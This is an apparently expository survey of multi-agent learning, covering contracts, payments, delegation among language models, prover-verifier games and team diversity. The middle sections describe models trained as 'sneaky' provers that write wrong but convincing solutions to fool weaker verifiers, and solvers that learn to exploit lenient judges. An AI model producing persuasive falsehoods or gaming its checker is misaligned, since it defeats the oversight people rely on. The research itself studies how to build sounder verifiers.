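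The coordinator also needs to try workers on unfamiliar jobs. Shu and Tian picked some workers at random at the start of an episode and gave each a random goal for the whole episode. A failure was then evidence about the worker's skill or preferences, whereas ordinary random exploration would change a contract at any moment, often before the worker had time to finish.

The training population had 40 workers, with 4 in each episode of Resource Collection and 8 in each episode of Crafting. The trained coordinator earned about as much as one with access to every worker's true skills and preferences. When Shu and Tian replaced the performance history with recordings of each worker's 20 latest episodes, the coordinator learned extremely slowly in Resource Collection and not at all in Crafting. They argue that a worker's past behaviour depends on the contracts it received, so recordings seldom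 cover everything it can do.

In one test, Shu and Tian replaced 75% of the team with new workers after every 2,000 episodes. The coordinator quickly adapted to each new team and earned only slightly less reward than one that knew the workers' true types. A coordinator trained with ordinary exploration never reached a comparable reward in this test, although the two did about equally well with a fixed population. So the coordinator had learned how to find out what each worker was good at, rather than memorizing it. However, 2,000 episodes is a long time to learn about a small team, and few real clients would pay for that many trial jobs.

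Most of the workers followed fixed rules, taking the shortest path to the nearest place where they could pursue their goals, and only the coordinator learned. Shu and Tian replaced some of these workers' moves with random ones, and up to about 20% random moves made little difference. They also trained 40 workers by reinforcement learning, ten for each of the four resources, and then trained a coordinator to manage them. This coordinator learned more slowly but eventually did about as well as one managing rule-following workers.

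None of these workers learned to bargain, because they weren't trained to maximise their own long-run income. A worker trained that way could learn to hold out for more pay. Suppose it can dig its favourite resource and would accept a bonus of 1. If it turned down every offer of 1 for long enough, the coordinator would infer from the worker's performance history that it works only for 2, and would learn to pay 2.

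### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Economists call this relationship the principal-agent problem and have studied it for decades. A principal pays an agent to do a task but sees only the result, not how hard the agent tried. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined this theory with reinforcement learning and let both sides learn. In the terms used here, the principal is a coordinator and the agent is a worker. At each step, the coordinator offers a contract that lists a payment for every possible outcome. The worker sees the contract and chooses an action, which affects the probability of each outcome. Payments cannot be negative, so the coordinator cannot fine the worker for a failure.

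The paper includes a small example. In its final step, the worker can make an effort at a cost of 4/5, or take a free action. Effort raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9. A success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the coordinator. If the coordinator pays $b$ for a success and nothing for a failure, the worker will make the effort when

$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b, \qquad \text{that is, when } b \ge 1.$$

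At a payment of exactly 1, the worker earns 0.1 on average from either action, and the paper assumes that it then takes the one the coordinator prefers. The coordinator earns $0.9 \times (14/9 - 1) = 0.5$. If the coordinator paid nothing, the worker would take the free action and the coordinator would earn $0.1 \times 14/9$, or about 0.16.

The coordinator earns 0.1 less because it cannot see the worker's effort. If it saw the effort, it could pay 0.8 for it directly and earn $0.9 \times 14/9 - 0.8 = 0.6$. The 0.1 goes to the worker instead, because a payment large enough to make effort worthwhile also rewards occasional lucky successes without effort, and the coordinator cannot recover the difference by fining failures.

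The full example has two such steps, and the worker faces the same choice in the second step whatever happened in the first. The coordinator pays 1 for each success and earns 1 in total, while the worker earns 0.2. The coordinator could earn slightly more by threatening to pay nothing in the second step if the first one failed. A first success would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the worker, so the coordinator could pay 0.9 for it instead of 1. The coordinator's total would rise to about 1.06. (The paper gives 1.04, which leaves out the lucky successes that can still follow a failed first step.) But carrying out the threat would cut the coordinator's earnings in the second step from 0.5 to 0.16, and a worker that had tried hard and been unlucky would lose too. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of policies in which each side makes its best choice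 at every point in the game, including points that the two had not planned to reach. This rules out threats that would leave the coordinator worse off if it carried them out.

Training alternates between the two agents. The worker first learns the best response to any contract while the coordinator's policy stays fixed. The coordinator then learns which contracts are best against those responses while the worker's policy stays fixed. These two stages repeat until nothing changes. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in a game with $T$ steps, this procedure finds the equilibrium in at most $T + 1$ rounds if each stage is solved exactly. The first round gets the contracts for the last step right, because no later payments can affect them, and each further round gets at least one earlier step right. In each state, the coordinator finds the contract that pays the least while still making the worker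 prefer a given action, then chooses the action that leaves the coordinator with the most reward after payment.

Exact solutions matter because a small underpayment can sharply reduce the coordinator's earnings. If the coordinator in the example paid 0.99 instead of 1, the worker would switch to the free action, and the coordinator's earnings would fall from 0.5 to about 0.06. Overpaying is much safer, since the coordinator would still earn about 0.46 if it paid 1.05. Ivanov and colleagues propose small extra payments, which they call nudging, to guard against errors in what the coordinator has learned. The extra payment has to be larger when the results of two actions are more alike. An extra 0.1 for a success adds 0.08 to the advantage of effort when the chances of success are 0.9 with effort and 0.1 without it, but only 0.01 when they are 0.6 and 0.5.

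In randomly generated games, the learned payments brought the coordinator within 1 to 2% of the best possible result, even without nudging. Ivanov and colleagues tested the payments on a worker that always responded perfectly and that the coordinator had not trained with. During training, though, the coordinator had access to estimates of each action's value from the worker it trained with. A company that hires another company's agent would seldom have that access.

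### Payments in the Coin Game

The larger experiment used the Coin Game, a two-player social dilemma. In Ivanov and colleagues' version, a red and a blue player move around a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps and pick up red and blue coins. A coin is worth 1 to the player of the same colour and 0.2 to the other player. The pair does best if each player leaves the other's coins alone, but self-interested players learn to take any coin nearby. A blue player that takes a red coin gains 0.2, but the pair's total falls by 0.8 if the red player would otherwise have collected it.

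The coordinator, which is outside the game, recommends an action to each player and pays them according to what both do, so actions are no longer hidden in this experiment. It aims to raise the players' total reward while paying as little as possible, and its reward function weights that total ten times as heavily as the money it spends. Ivanov and colleagues also required the payments to make following the recommendation the better choice for each player, whatever the other does. Without this requirement, the coordinator would have to rely on both learners settling on the same equilibrium, which independent learners often fail to do.

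In training, the players reached the same total reward as a pair built to maximize it directly, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new players from scratch with the learned payments in place. The total reward and the share paid out stayed close to the training figures, and the new players followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90% of states. A player's learned policy earned about the same on average as the recommended one, so ignoring the recommendations brought little or no gain. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to work well.

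The main comparison was with a simple hand-written scheme that spent the same share of the total but paid out a constant proportion of rewards in every state. The players did significantly worse under it than under the learned scheme, because it overpaid in states where they would have cooperated anyway and underpaid in states where grabbing a coin was still the better choice.

All the money came from outside the game. A public body might subsidize cooperation like this, but a private coordinator would need to earn back what it pays. The players also chose only between moves on a grid, whereas later coordinators that write subtasks for language models have to choose from an enormous range of possible instructions.

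### Contracts that the agents propose to each other

Payments can also come from the agents themselves. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game begins. The contract transfers reward between agents under stated conditions, and the gains and losses sum to zero. If the other agents accept the contract, it binds everyone for the whole episode. Otherwise, the original rewards apply.

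The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives the highest possible total reward. It holds if all agents can fully observe the state of the game, the set of possible contracts is rich enough, and agents cannot break an agreement once they have accepted it.

In the four-agent cleaning example from the previous section, everyone gets 2 if all clean and 0 if nobody does, but each agent gains 0.25 by stopping. One agent proposes that anyone who fails to clean must pay the others 1 in total. Under this rule, an agent that stops loses 0.75, so all four clean. Everyone gains from the rule, so all have a reason to accept it.

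But the proposer can ask for more by adding a clause under which each of the others pays it 2. They then end up with 0, the same as if they refused, and in the equilibrium they accept. The proposer receives $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$. The group's total is as high as it can be, as the theorem guarantees, but the proposer takes all of it because no other agent can make an offer. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a fair division.

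The theorem also does not establish that learners will find such a contract. A set of contracts rich enough for the theorem is far too large to search by trial and error. Ivanov and colleagues point out that in the experiments the designers wrote the conditions for payment by hand, using what they knew about each game, and the agents chose only a single number. In a game like Cleanup, such a contract might require the other agents to pay a cleaner for each piece of waste it removes. The agents would learn how much to pay, but the designer would already have identified waste removal as the behaviour worth paying for. Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and colleagues tested the method on single-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution management and shared resources in the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024).

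Ivanov and colleagues let their coordinator learn both the conditions for payment and the amounts. They present the constant-proportion scheme in the Coin Game as an adaptation of the peer contracts. The adaptation is loose, because the scheme adds money from outside instead of moving it between the players, and has no proposal or vote. The scheme's poor result shows that untargeted payments work less well than targeted ones, but it is weak evidence about contracts between peers.

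### Delegation among priced language models

The experiments that Lu and colleagues published in August 2026 bring assignment and payment together in one paper, though in separate tests. In the tests on school mathematics, where only the central coordinator learned, its reward for each attempt at a question was

$$r = R_{\text{corr}} - 100\,(C_{\text{solve}} + C_{\text{edge}}) + R_{\text{fail}},$$

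where $R_{\text{corr}}$ is 1 for a right answer, $C_{\text{solve}}$ is the price of the answer in dollars, $C_{\text{edge}}$ is the fee for handovers, and $R_{\text{fail}}$ is −1 after a third miss. The researchers made up the prices. A million tokens of output, the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes, cost \$3.00 from Nemotron 3 Ultra, \$1.50 from the better Llama model and \$0.10 from the weaker one.

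The table compares the fixed chain with free delegation, where any model could pass a question to any other. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

| Rules | Who decides | Return per episode | Accuracy | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | learned coordinator | 27.6 | 98.2% | \$0.033 |
| Chain | every question to Ultra | 23.9 | 97.1% | \$0.063 |
| Free delegation | learned coordinator | 25.2 | 96.1% | \$0.043 |
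| Free delegation | every question to Ultra | 23.3 | 97.1% | \$0.068 |
| Same questions as free delegation | coordinator from the chain, frozen | 28.7 | 98.6% | \$0.024 |

Both learned coordinators earned more than the Ultra-only rule in all 20 runs. The Ultra-only rule earned slightly less under free delegation because that setting added a fee for starting Ultra.

The coordinator trained under free delegation was less accurate than Ultra alone, although it could ask all three models at once and needed only one right answer. It scored 3.5 points lower than the frozen chain coordinator, with about 1.9 points of the gap due to higher costs and 1.6 due to wrong answers. Each wrong answer misses the point for a right answer and loses another for failing. The coordinator also called the weakest model more often and sometimes paid several models to answer the same question.

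The comparison is also biased in favour of the chain coordinator, because Lu and colleagues froze it before this test, whereas the other coordinator's figures come from the last 100 episodes of its training. The chain coordinator earned 27.6 while it was still training, so about a third of the gap may be unrelated to the delegation rules.

Under the chain rules, the trained coordinator relied mostly on the better Llama model, used Ultra for a sizeable share of attempts and almost never used the weakest model. It is less clear whether the coordinator learned which questions suited which model. One version received a table of each model's success rates at different difficulty levels, but this made no measurable difference. The coordinator earned 27.56 with the table and 27.65 without it.

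The coordinator might have got this result simply by sending each question to the better Llama model first and, if the answer was wrong, to Ultra. With the free check after every attempt, a one-line rule that did the same might perform about as well as the trained network, but Lu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They held back the 1,319 questions of the official test set, but the reported figures come from the 6,473 training questions, each of which came up about five times per run.

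### Returning favours and buying help

Lu and colleagues then studied agents that have to decide whether to help each other, starting with a two-step example worked out on paper. In the first step, agent A can give up 0.1 to give agent B 1. In the second step, B can give A 9 without giving up anything. B also receives either 0 or 10 at random in that step, with an average of 5 whatever the two agents do.

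If B's choice can depend on what A did, B can make its help conditional on A helping first. A then gives up 0.1 and receives 9, for a return of 8.9, and B's return is $1 + 5 = 6$. If each agent's policy can depend only on the current state, B cannot tell whether A helped. A then has no reason to help, and B gets no more than 5 in any equilibrium.

The example makes a sound point about memory. The usual Markov policy responds to the current state alone, so it cannot return a favour unless the state includes some record of it. But the benefit goes to B. Without memory, there is also an equilibrium in which B always helps, and A then gets 9 without giving up anything. Everything also depends on B's help being free. If it cost B even 0.01, B would refuse in the last step whatever A had done, and A, expecting this, would not help either. Lu and colleagues found these equilibria by calculation,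 so the example does not show that learners would discover reciprocity. (Weis and colleagues had trained agents that did learn to respond to one another's earlier moves, but in games of 100 rounds.)

In the last experiment, both agents learn. They take turns over 20 steps, and on its turn, each can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 100. Both agents use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, and each counts only its own reward. After 5,000 episodes, neither agent ever helped, and both had a return of 0.

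Lu and colleagues then gave each agent one unit of virtual money. Before each agent's turn, the other agent could pay one unit for help if it had one. The agents observe the balance as part of the state, so it serves as a short record of past help. After 5,000 episodes, the agents paid for help at every step. Each agent received help ten times and gave it ten times, for a return of $10 \times 100 - 10 \times 1 = 990$.

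The money adds nothing to an agent's reward. An agent that spends its unit loses only the chance to spend it later, and it earns the unit back on its next turn, so learning to buy help worth 100 is easy. In *Action markets in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), an earlier study that Lu and colleagues cite, agents paid each other out of their rewards, so a buyer had to give up something of value.

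The designers also fixed the price at one unit, and Lu and colleagues list pricing among the problems they have not addressed. If the agents paid each other in real reward, any price between 1 and 100 would leave both better off, and they would have to agree on a price. A seller that insisted on 90 and a buyer that offered 10 might never trade.

The rule that an agent must help once it has been paid matters even more, because the agent never decides whether the deal is worth accepting. If it could refuse, it would do so in step 20, the last one, to avoid losing 1, since the money it received would have nothing left to buy. An agent paid in step 19 could then buy nothing in step 20, so it would refuse as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Since both agents know which step they are in, two perfectly rational agents with the right to refuse would end up with 0 each, like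 the pair without money.

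## Agents that learn to check another agent's answers, from 2021

The payment schemes in the previous section relied on a coordinator that could tell whether a worker had succeeded. Shu and Tian's coordinator saw whether a worker had reached its goal, and Lu and colleagues' had a reference solution for every question. In practice, a coordinator often has to judge work it could not have done itself, submitted by a worker that gains if the coordinator accepts the work. Since 2021, researchers have trained verifiers for this situation, usually alongside the agent whose work they check.

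### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up a game between two neural networks. Both see a problem $x$ with a yes-or-no answer $y$. The stronger network, the prover, sends a message $z$. The verifier is too weak to solve the problem alone. It reads the problem and the message and gives a probability $p_v$ to each answer. The two networks minimize different losses:

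$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(\text{yes} \mid x, z)\right].$$

The verifier's loss falls as it gives more probability to the right answer. The prover's loss falls as the verifier gives more probability to "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" is right, both losses are 0.11. If "no" is right, the prover's loss is still 0.11 but the verifier's is 2.30. The two agents therefore have the same incentive when the right answer is "yes" and opposite incentives when it is "no".

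The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985 and studies what a weak but honest verifier can learn from a powerful but untrustworthy prover. A good protocol is complete, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier of a yes answer when it is correct, and sound, meaning that no prover can do so when it is wrong. A verifier needs both properties, since it could be complete just by accepting everything or sound just by rejecting everything. Soundness is harder to test because it covers every possible prover, including those the verifier did not encounter in training.

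### Eight orders of play

What the two networks learn depends on which one commits to a policy first. In this analysis, a move is the choice of a whole policy, and the problem can appear before, between or after the two moves, which gives eight possible orders. For each order, Anil and colleagues asked whether a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

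| Order | Is a good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both at once, then problem | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
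| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, then both at once | no | no | trivial verifier |

The verifier becomes trivial whenever it chooses its policy after seeing the problem. The policy then only has to work for that one problem, so the best choice is to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", without checking anything or using the prover's input.

When the prover commits first, it does best by telling the verifier nothing, an outcome called flood-the-zone. Suppose half the correct answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier will give "yes" a probability of zero whenever the correct answer is no, and the prover's loss becomes infinite. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier will give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69.

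When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, both good and useless protocols are stable. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages are noise, the verifier has no reason to read them. This is called a coordination problem because neither agent can improve the outcome by changing its strategy alone.

If the verifier commits to its checking rule first, the prover can exploit any loophole in it, so the verifier's best choice is a rule without loopholes. The proof assumes that such a rule is among the verifier's options. Computing this order of play with neural networks takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation, which approximates simultaneous play. They then tested whether the resulting verifier could withstand a prover that adapted to it.

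### A prover that sends coordinates

In the main experiment, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, either red or blue. The prover saw the whole image and argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only parts of the image, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, determined where it looked. When there was a blue plus, the prover learned to send its position. When there was none, the prover sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier learned to reject it.

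The design steered the networks toward much of this protocol. The verifier's architecture used the message to shift where it looked, so the message could hardly represent anything except a location. The networks still had to learn which location to send and what to accept there.

High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence that the verifier was checking the prover's answers. It might have learned what Anil and colleagues call the prover's "tell", a feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by adjusting the messages directly to make the verifier accept a claim. The verifier accepted all true claims under both attacks. It scored 1.0 for resisting false claims against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the adjusted messages.

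For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained a verifier beside a fully cooperative prover, one rewarded whenever the verifier gave the right answer. This verifier also accepted all true claims, but its score for resisting false ones was 0.0. (The tables label the score precision, but a verifier that accepts everything when half the claims are true has a precision of 0.5. The zero fits the other name in the captions, specificity, the share of false claims rejected.)

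A cooperative prover can send the answer in a private code, and the verifier scores best by accepting it. The verifier receives no false claims during training, so it gets no reward for checking the image. An attacker can then fool it just by sending the code for "yes". In contrast, the verifier from the prover-verifier game received false claims throughout training, so it had to find a feature that the prover could not fake.

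The good result comes from the best of four training runs, measured when that run's fluctuating performance was at its best. It shows that the game can produce a sound verifier, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### Language models as provers, in 2024

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI played the game with GPT-4-family models on grade-school word problems. The models and problems are now dated, but the experiment remains the main test of whether training against a small verifier also helps people. The verifier judged whether a written solution reached the right answer, and in the main runs it had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

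Training ran in rounds. First, the verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using reference answers as labels. Then the prover learned by reinforcement while the verifier stayed fixed. A prompt told the prover to be either helpful, which meant writing correct and convincing solutions, or sneaky, which meant writing incorrect and convincing ones. The next verifier started afresh, but its training data now included the solutions that had fooled the last one. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch, the prover's reward was

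$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover that wrote a correct but unconvincing solution got −1, whereas a wrong solution with a score of 0.3 above average got only −0.3. The reward therefore put convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, and it worked worse. They attribute this to the two roles quickly developing different styles, which let a verifier sort solutions by style without checking them. Under the correctness-first reward, a tiny network trained to tell the roles apart could do so throughout training. Under the other reward, it was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. The "tell" from the 2021 experiments had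 reappeared, and changing the reward largely removed it.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers, which shared no weights with the helpful one, against the verifier from each round. After the first round, none fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Some still fooled a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the last of the five rounds. The new provers came from the same model family as the original, so the verifiers were tested against new but fairly similar opponents.

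Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor tuning as the cause.

### The effect on human judges, and the cost

Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem several times and eventually made little sense to a reader. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. The helpful prover's solutions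 became easier for people to judge over the rounds, and by the end were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's.

The helpful prover's accuracy improved about half as much as it had with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax. They suspect that their estimate of the tax is too high, because the same text had to serve as both the prover's working and its explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* separates these two roles. A solver first trains for correctness alone, and a second model, the translator, then learns to turn the solver's solution into a form that a weaker model can check.

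People became worse at spotting sneaky solutions over the rounds, which suggests that what fools a small model also fools a hurried person. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with 10 judges. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

### What one message cannot prove

In both experiments, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that this limits what the verifier can check. One message is enough for problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have a short proof, such as the position of a blue plus. If the verifier can ask many questions, one after another, it can in principle check a larger class, PSPACE. This class includes questions with no known short proof, such as who wins certain board games with perfect play. These results assume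 ideal agents, so they limit what training could achieve but do not show that training will achieve it.

Hammond and Adam-Day also qualify the theorem supporting a verifier that commits first. It holds when the prover always gives the same message for the same problem and the verifier mixes rules from a fixed set. They construct a decision problem outside these restrictions that has a valid protocol, but where being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

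Hammond and Adam-Day apply their protocols to a puzzle about whether two networks of points have the same structure, and to a task in which a language model decides whether a program meets its specification. Their own verifiers learn from examples with known answers, and can be trained to minimize either average error or worst error. Minimizing average error allows a few programs that would fool the verifier, provided they are rare in the data. Minimizing worst error does not allow these exceptions and is closer to soundness, but a finite set of examples may not contain the program that a prover would find to fool the verifier.

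### A solver and a verifier that improve together

In *RL Tango* (2025), the solver is a language model with 7 billion parameters, specialized in mathematics, that writes solutions in steps. It is not trained to deceive the verifier, a second model of the same size that starts out weaker at mathematics. The verifier marks every step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It is trained using reference answers, without labels for individual steps. It earns 1 if its verdict matches whether the final answer is right, plus a bonus for following the required format.

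The solver receives a reward for a correct final answer and a smaller one for each step the verifier approves. The smaller reward is divided by the number of steps so that the solver gains nothing by adding unnecessary ones. The two agents take turns training, with three solver updates for every verifier update.

At first the verifier learned to call every solution incorrect. If 80 of 100 early solutions are wrong, that verdict is right 80% of the time without any checking. *RL Tango* corrects this by weighting correct and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so in this example each correct solution counts twice as much as each wrong one.

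After 200 updates, a solver trained with a verifier averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for a solver trained on final answers alone. The often-cited doubling on the AIME 2025 competition, from 10% to 20%, is a rise from three problems to six. Both solvers received the same number of updates, but the one with a verifier also benefited from a second model's computation, so the comparison does not hold total computation equal.

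*RL Tango* also tested its verifier on solutions that its partner had not written, using ProcessBench, a public collection of solutions to mathematics problems in which annotators have marked the errors. The benchmark's score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that approved everything would get zero. The table compares the *RL Tango* verifier with an ordinary model of the same size and family, and with Skywork-PRM-7B, a model built to grade reasoning steps.

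| ProcessBench subset | *RL Tango* verifier | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 | 36.5 | 70.8 |
| MATH | 48.2 | 36.6 | 53.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8 | 29.7 | 22.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.3 | 27.4 | 21.0 |
| Average | 43.9 | 32.6 | 42.1 |

The verifier's skill carries over to other models' work, most clearly on the two hardest subsets. But the verifier is still far from reliable, and it can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. In one published example, the solver's answer is that 1,000 integers satisfy a condition, and the verifier correctly rejects it. However, the verifier's own working wrongly excludes 1 and counts 899 integers in a range that omits 100, which is also valid. The correct total is 901. Training did not penalize these mistakes because the verifier's reward depends only on its final verdict.

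### A judge without reference answers

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed the reference answers. One language model with 3 billion parameters plays three roles. The proposer writes questions, the solver answers them, and the judge scores both questions and answers from 1 to 10, following a written rubric that puts correctness first. All three roles share and update the same network.

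Half of the solver's reward is the judge's score, rescaled to 0 to 1, and the other half is for correct formatting. The proposer's reward gives equal weight to the judge's rating of the question, to formatting, and to difficulty, which is 1 minus the solver's average score. The judge is rewarded only for printing exactly one score in the right place, so a judge that gave every answer the top score would get the same reward as one that scored every answer correctly.

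Even so, the model's average score on a wide range of tests with known answers rose from 55.3% to 59.9% when it started from 967 real questions without their answers, and to 58.5% when it started from 16 questions of its own. The judge's scores must therefore have been at least partly accurate. Ordinary supervised training on the same 967 questions with their answers lowered the average to 53.9%, though Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being small and very varied.

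Leaving out the judge's own training lowered the solver's average accuracy by 2.63 points. Because the judge trains only on format, its training more likely helped by reducing unreadable scores, which force the system to fall back on a neutral value, than by improving its judgment. The average fell further, by 3.72 points, when Chen and colleagues stopped discarding questions that the judge had rated poorly. Neither result shows how well the judge would do on answers from other models.

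### Better checking or drift into agreement

Researchers disagree about whether joint training makes a verifier better or gradually worse. The worry is that the solver learns to write what the verifier accepts, and the verifier fails to notice. Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and training raises the share of its answers that the verifier accepts to 95%. If the solver is no more accurate than before, 30 of every 100 answers are still wrong, and the verifier rejects at most 5 of them.

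The case for joint training is that a verifier needs fresh mistakes to learn from. *RL Tango* tests this with an easy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can check every step. When the solver stayed fixed, the verifier improved for a while and then levelled off. When the verifier stayed fixed, its poor feedback misled the solver, which became less accurate than one trained without a verifier. Both did best when they trained together. One weakness of the test is that each verifier marked its own partner's solutions, and a better solver may be easier to mark. The fixed verifier's score did shift as its partner changed, but only slightly, so this probably does not account for the whole difference. The rounds at OpenAI also support the case for joint training, since verifiers trained on earlier deceptions withstood new attackers for longer.

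There is also direct evidence of drift. Kirchner and colleagues ran a version in which the prover had no role and its only reward was the verifier's score. They let each round continue until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right, by which time it had learned to earn high scores with mostly wrong solutions. In the cooperative pair of 2021, the verifier believed every false claim. *RL Tango* guards against this kind of exploitation by reducing the weight on the verifier's step marks from 0.1 to 0.001 in the standard set-up, so that by the end the solver learns almost entirely from reference answers. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, poor prompts and settings could lead the proposer to ask only for open-ended writing, after which the model did worse on most tests.

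The two sets of results are compatible, because only the verifiers that improved had labels, based on reference answers, showing when they had accepted a mistake. In the score-only version at OpenAI, each new verifier trained on the last prover's failures with the correct labels attached, and the prover generally needed more steps to fool it. Eventually, the prover failed to fool some medium-sized verifiers in all 8,000 steps. An opponent that looks for weaknesses also helps. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues in which training the provers made the verifier more accurate when two provers argued against each other, but not when one argued alone.

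This leaves a gap on problems nobody has solved, where verifiers would be most useful. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to others, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this. *Multi-Agent Evolve* uses no reference answers during training. Its solver improved over more than 250 steps, which is evidence against a rapid collapse, but the judge could still have grown more lenient while the solver improved for other reasons. The 967 starting questions came from public datasets that include answers, so an easy way to check would be to compare the judge's scores with those answers before and after training.

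## When differences between agents help a team, from 2023

In the checking games, the designers gave the prover and the verifier different jobs from the start. In many other teams, the agents have the same abilities and a common goal, and the designer has to decide whether to let them develop different policies. Whether they do depends largely on how many neural networks the team uses.

### One network or several

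When all the agents share one network, every agent's experience helps to train it. If five robots each take 1,000 steps, a shared network learns from all 5,000, while five separate networks would learn from only 1,000 each. The drawback is that a shared network responds the same way to the same observation, whichever agent made it, so the agents tend to behave alike.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, show how sharing a network can fail. A rigid bar links a large robot and a small one, and the pair has to get through a wall with a large gap and a small gap. Neither robot observes its own size. When the robots shared a network, they never got through, because neither could tell which gap to take. When each had its own network, each learned to head for the gap that fitted it. A shared network that received each robot's size as an input might have learned to do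 the same.

Agents that share a network can still behave differently if they observe different things. In another task, the two robots were identical but the bar carried an off-centre weight. Teams with shared and separate networks both earned the maximum reward, because the robots that shared a network could infer their roles from what they observed. When Bettini and colleagues added random noise to the trained robots' observations, the team with separate networks coped better, because each robot's role was fixed and didn't have to be inferred from readings that might be wrong.

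### A measure of behavioural diversity

System neural diversity, or SND, compares what agents would do if they observed the same thing. For each observation, a policy gives a bell curve of likely actions. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how much it would take to turn one agent's curve into another's. If both agents are nearly certain of their actions, it is simply the distance between the two actions. SND is the average over all pairs of the $n$ agents and over a set $O$ of observations, which the researchers collect while the team is acting:

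$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\;\sum_{o \in O} W_2\bigl(\pi_i(o), \pi_j(o)\bigr).$$

If two robots would move at speed 0 and a third at speed 3 given the same observation, the distances between pairs of robots are 0, 3 and 3. The diversity is the mean of these distances, which is 2.

If every pair of agents is a distance $x$ apart, SND is $x$ whatever the size of the team. If the agents form $k$ equal groups, with identical behaviour inside each group and a distance $x$ between groups, it is

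$$x\,\frac{n(k-1)}{k(n-1)}.$$

Two robots with different roles therefore score $x$, and four robots that fill the same two roles score $2x/3$. In a navigation task with two goals, Bettini and colleagues measured 1.49, 0.98, 0.85 and 0.81 for teams of two, four, six and eight robots. With $x = 1.49$, the formula predicts 0.99, 0.89 and 0.85 for the larger teams. An older measure, hierarchic social entropy, rose from 1.49 to 1.91 over the same teams, so it did not reflect the increasing duplication of roles.

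Because SND is an average, it can hide a lone specialist in a large team. A team of five with one goalkeeper and four players who behave identically scores $0.4x$, but a team of 100 with one specialist and 99 identical agents scores only $0.02x$. A high score also does not show that the differences are useful.

### Setting diversity to a chosen level

Earlier methods encouraged diversity by giving agents a bonus for being different, which changes the goal they are trained on. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, left the reward alone and built the level of diversity into the policies. Their method, DiCo, makes each agent's policy the sum of a shared part $s$ and a rescaled individual part $u_i$:

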